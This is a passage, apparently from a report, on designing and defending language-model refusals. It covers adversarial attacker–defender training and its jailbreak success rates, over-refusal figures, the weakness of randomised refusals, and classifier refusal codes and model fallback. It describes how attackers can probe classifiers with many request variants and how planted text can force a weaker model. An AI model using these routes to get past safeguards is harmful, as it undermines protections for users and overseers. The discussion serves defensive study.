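For chat models, the evidence on varying refusals is mixed. Replacing stock apologies with reasons reduced over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiments, but paraphrasing the apologies made one model answer harmful requests more often. Developers also have to produce and check the varied examples.

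Training against an opponent instead aims for consistent decisions. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model, which rewrites requests without changing their meaning, together with a defender model, which replies to them. Training favours rewrites that make the defender comply with harmful requests or avoid answering harmless ones. This pushes the defender to judge what someone wants rather than how the request sounds.

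To see how much the adaptation mattered, the researchers also trained a defender against an attacker that learned the required format but never improved its attacks. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on three collections of jailbreak prompts:

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacker | Adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
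| Do Anything Now | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

The adapting attacker helped, but most of the improvement came from the fixed attacker, which accounted for 53 of the 61 percentage points on WildJailbreak.

The defence also worked fairly well against attacks optimised for the retrained model. Two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, down from 45.0% and 48.8%. A method that can produce unreadable text still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. Paulus and colleagues had trained the model only against readable attacks.

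The effect on over-refusal varied between test sets. A Llama model trained this way answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8%, but the share it answered in XSTest rose slightly. Each training run took up to 48 hours on 16 powerful graphics processors.

### Randomised replies

Randomly varying the layout of a computer's memory protects it because an attacker needs to know the layout. Forrest and colleagues described this variation as a new secret for each machine, much like a password. Randomly varying a model's apologies gives less protection, because someone who encodes a harmful request doesn't need to know which apology the model would have used.

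Randomising the wording of refusals might hinder an attacker who forbids one exact phrase, but no study described here shows that it makes a model safer overall. It takes little compute but makes refusals harder to count, and the mix of phrases could still identify the model.

Randomising the decision would be worse. If a model refused a harmful request 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, someone who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Legitimate users would also find the same harmless question answered one day and refused the next. This would go against Forrest and colleagues' rule of preserving the behaviour that users depend on, which for a safety-trained model includes the decision whether to refuse.

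### Separate classifiers and refusal codes

A service can give software a uniform refusal signal while varying the text people read. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier declines a request to one of several recent Claude models, the response includes a fixed refusal code and usually a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. It can also include an explanation, but Anthropic tells developers not to build software that depends on that text, because it may change.

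The code makes refusals easy to log without searching responses for apologies. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, records both the code and the category in its evaluation software, so auditors can separate the classifier's blocks from other failures.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when Claude itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, so software that looks only for the refusal code will miss it. Classifier refusals count as successful responses, so a system that monitors only error rates will miss those too.

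One reason to put a safeguard outside the model is that an attacker who manipulates the model doesn't automatically control the safeguard. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about protecting secrets in prompts, where every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Anthropic's documentation explains how its classifiers behave but includes no measurements of how well they resist attack.

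Classifiers also make mistakes, and Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger any content category. A clear code could also help attackers, since a program can try many versions of a request and record which ones the classifier blocks. To discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output. It does this only in categories where it has measured few false positives, and cybersecurity is not one of them.

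A shared classifier could also create a monoculture, because one flaw might affect every model that uses it. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and category, which may reduce this risk. Developers can also have the service retry a refused request on another Claude model, so one mistaken refusal does not have to stop the user's work.

Depending on the category, the retry may use a less capable model, and the service may send the rest of the conversation to that model for about an hour. Someone who planted text that triggered the classifier might therefore leave the user with a weaker model instead of no answer. The response includes the name of the model that produced it, so developers can make their applications check for the switch.
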